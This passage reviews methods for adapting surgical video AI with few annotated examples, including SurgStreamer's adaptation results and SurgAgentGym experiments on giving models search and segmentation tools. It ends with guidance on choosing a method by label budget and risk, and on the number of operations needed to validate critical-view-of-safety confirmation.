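SurgStreamer, trained on 43 gallbladder operations, scored about 0.61 on new patients from the same datasets. Without adaptation, it scored 0.235 on nine operations from the German hospitals in HeiChole, though the set of requests was slightly different. The researchers then kept the image encoder and the controller fixed and trained a small new network between them on one, three, five or ten annotated videos, repeating each test with five random choices of videos. They did the same for pituitary surgery with the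 PitVis videos.

| Annotated videos | HeiChole, gallbladder | PitVis, pituitary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.235 | – |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.269 | 0.212 |
| 5 | 0.303 | 0.253 |
| 10 | 0.327 | 0.304 |
| Full adaptation | 0.449 | 0.372 |

Adapting with one annotated HeiChole video gave a lower score than no adaptation. A likely reason is that this replaced a small network trained on 43 operations with one trained on a single patient. With three videos, the score was about the same as without adaptation, since it varied by 0.04 between random choices of videos. Ten videos gave a clear gain, but the score was still well below that of full adaptation, which used 21 videos for HeiChole and 15 for PitVis.

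Full adaptation also retrained the image encoder, so the table can't separate the effects of having fewer videos and training less of the system on the remaining gap. The researchers call the study exploratory because they had already looked at results on these test videos.

Some of the loss at the new hospitals came from HeiChole's rule of counting an instrument from when its tip appears, which shifts the time of the event. Without adaptation, SurgStreamer's F1 for the grasper's appearance was 0.38 with a two-second tolerance and 0.64 with 30 seconds. A hospital that only needs to know roughly when an instrument was in use may therefore need less adaptation than the two-second score suggests. But SurgStreamer also had trouble recognising some tools, with an average precision of 0.96 for the grasper but only 0.40 for the clip applier and 0.25 for scissors.

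For pituitary surgery with five annotated videos, an encoder already fine-tuned on gallbladder surgery scored 0.29, against 0.19 for the general DINOv3. After full adaptation to pituitary surgery, using three further videos to reset only the alert cut-offs raised the score from 0.372 to 0.397, the same as a controller trained on pituitary surgery from the start.

### Searching a library and marking the image

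Some researchers have tried to help general models without giving them labels for the task. Zhang and colleagues built SurgAgentGym, a test environment in which a model can use two tools before it answers. One searches a library of about 74,000 passages and clips from surgical textbooks, clinical guidelines, narrated teaching videos and case records. The model writes its own queries and chooses which type of source to search, up to twice per type. The other tool runs SAM 2, a general program for outlining objects, and returns the image with numbered regions. It doesn't name the regions, so the model still has to work out which one is, for example, the clip applier.

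Five models answered 952 difficult samples from SurgKnowBench with and without the tools, using otherwise identical instructions. The table shows the change in score, in points, when the tools were on. Weighted kappa is multiplied by 100.

| Model | Instruments, F1 | Boxes, F1 | Phases, accuracy | Actions, F1 | Critical view, kappa | Skill, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | +1.9 | +8.1 | +0.3 | +14.0 | +6.3 | −1.7 |
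| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +1.4 | +10.9 | +2.6 | +4.6 | −5.0 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.7 | +26.2 | −13.5 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +4.1 | +4.9 | +1.7 | +6.6 | +2.5 | +4.5 |
| Lingshu-32B | +9.7 | −2.4 | +2.3 | +16.5 | +0.9 | −5.7 |

All five models improved on instruments, phases and actions. Results on the critical view and on skill went in both directions.

The gains look better than they are because Zhang and colleagues kept only the samples on which a panel of open models had done worst. Those models therefore start near zero, and almost any change to their answers, even a random one, would raise their scores. Random guessing on these samples gets an average F1 of about 23 on instruments and an accuracy of about 20% on phases. With both tools, the best of 16 models reached only 16.4 on instruments and 7.4% on phases.

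The two proprietary models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were not on the panel. With tools, their action scores fell by 17.7 and 7.6 points compared with answering directly, while those of all 14 open models rose. The tools also gave no consistent benefit on the critical view test, which avoids the problem too because it kept all 96 original samples.

In the main test, the best score for actions was 27.6, from Pixtral-12B, below the 30.0 for always naming the most common action. Lingshu-32B beat that baseline in other runs, scoring 38.2 in the matched test and 45.8 with the library search switched off. The action test appears to contain only 50 frames, so a few answers can change these scores a lot. The results are too uncertain to conclude either that tools can't beat the baseline or that Lingshu has solved the task.

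### Why the tools failed

In the action test, the tools GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku used to mark regions returned nothing usable at least 90% of the time. GPT-4o-mini found 76% of the cases of "hold", the most common action, when it answered directly, but only 7% with the tools. The unhelpful results seem to have led it to change answers that were mostly right.

The models also searched for the wrong kind of evidence. On the critical view, about 81% of searches went to textbooks and guidelines, although an image of an adequate view would often be more useful than a description. The library was a smaller problem. Its top result was relevant to the query in 57% to 82% of searches, so Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the queries.

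More seriously, guideline text sometimes overrode a correct reading of the image. A guideline describes an adequate view in general but doesn't indicate whether the anatomy is visible in a given frame. A model that gives the text too much weight may mark a criterion as met because the passage describes it clearly, or change a correct "met" to "not met" because the wording is stricter than the surgeons' scoring.

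Raising the search limit from one per source type to three made skill ratings worse for both models tested, by about 7 and 12 points of kappa. Lingshu-32B did better on five of the seven tasks without the search tool. Replacing SAM 2 with a version adapted to surgery didn't help the two models draw boxes either.

Across four models, the library was used in 72% of successful attempts and 65% of failed ones, while regions were marked in 56% of successful attempts and 70% of failed ones. These figures don't show that searching caused the successes, because the models used different tools for different tasks and only 195 of 3,328 attempts succeeded.

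### Choosing a method for the labels available

A hospital with no labelled examples can write descriptions of its surgical phases for a recent model trained on lectures, or ask a recent general model to name common instruments. The results may be good enough to sort an archive of recordings, where a wrong label wastes a few seconds of someone's time. Giving the model a search tool is worth trying only if the hospital also tests the model without it.

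If a hospital has a few dozen labelled frames and may send its video to an outside company, putting examples in the prompt is the quickest method to try, though it isn't suitable for drawing boxes. If the video has to stay in the hospital, SPA is a better choice for recognising phases because it uses openly available weights and ran on a single graphics card. One frame per phase is too few for a plain classifier, and about 16 per phase, taken from several patients, seems a sensible minimum.

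With three to ten annotated videos, it makes sense to train a small network on top of an encoder pretrained on surgical video, and to compare the result with the unadapted system before replacing it. From about 15 videos, the SurgStreamer results favour retraining the encoder as well, and fine-tuning with LoRA is another option.

The harm an error could do matters as much as the number of labels. A phase model with an F1 of 55 might be useful for estimating when an operating room will be free, because staff can check the estimate against the operation itself. None of these methods is accurate enough to confirm the critical view of safety, and a hospital with few labels could not show that one was. If a program makes no wrong confirmations on n inadequate views from different patients, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is still about 3/n. That limit is about 10% with 30 patients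 and 1% with 300. So even if a few examples were enough to train a model for this task, a hospital would still need hundreds of labelled operations to find out whether it had worked.
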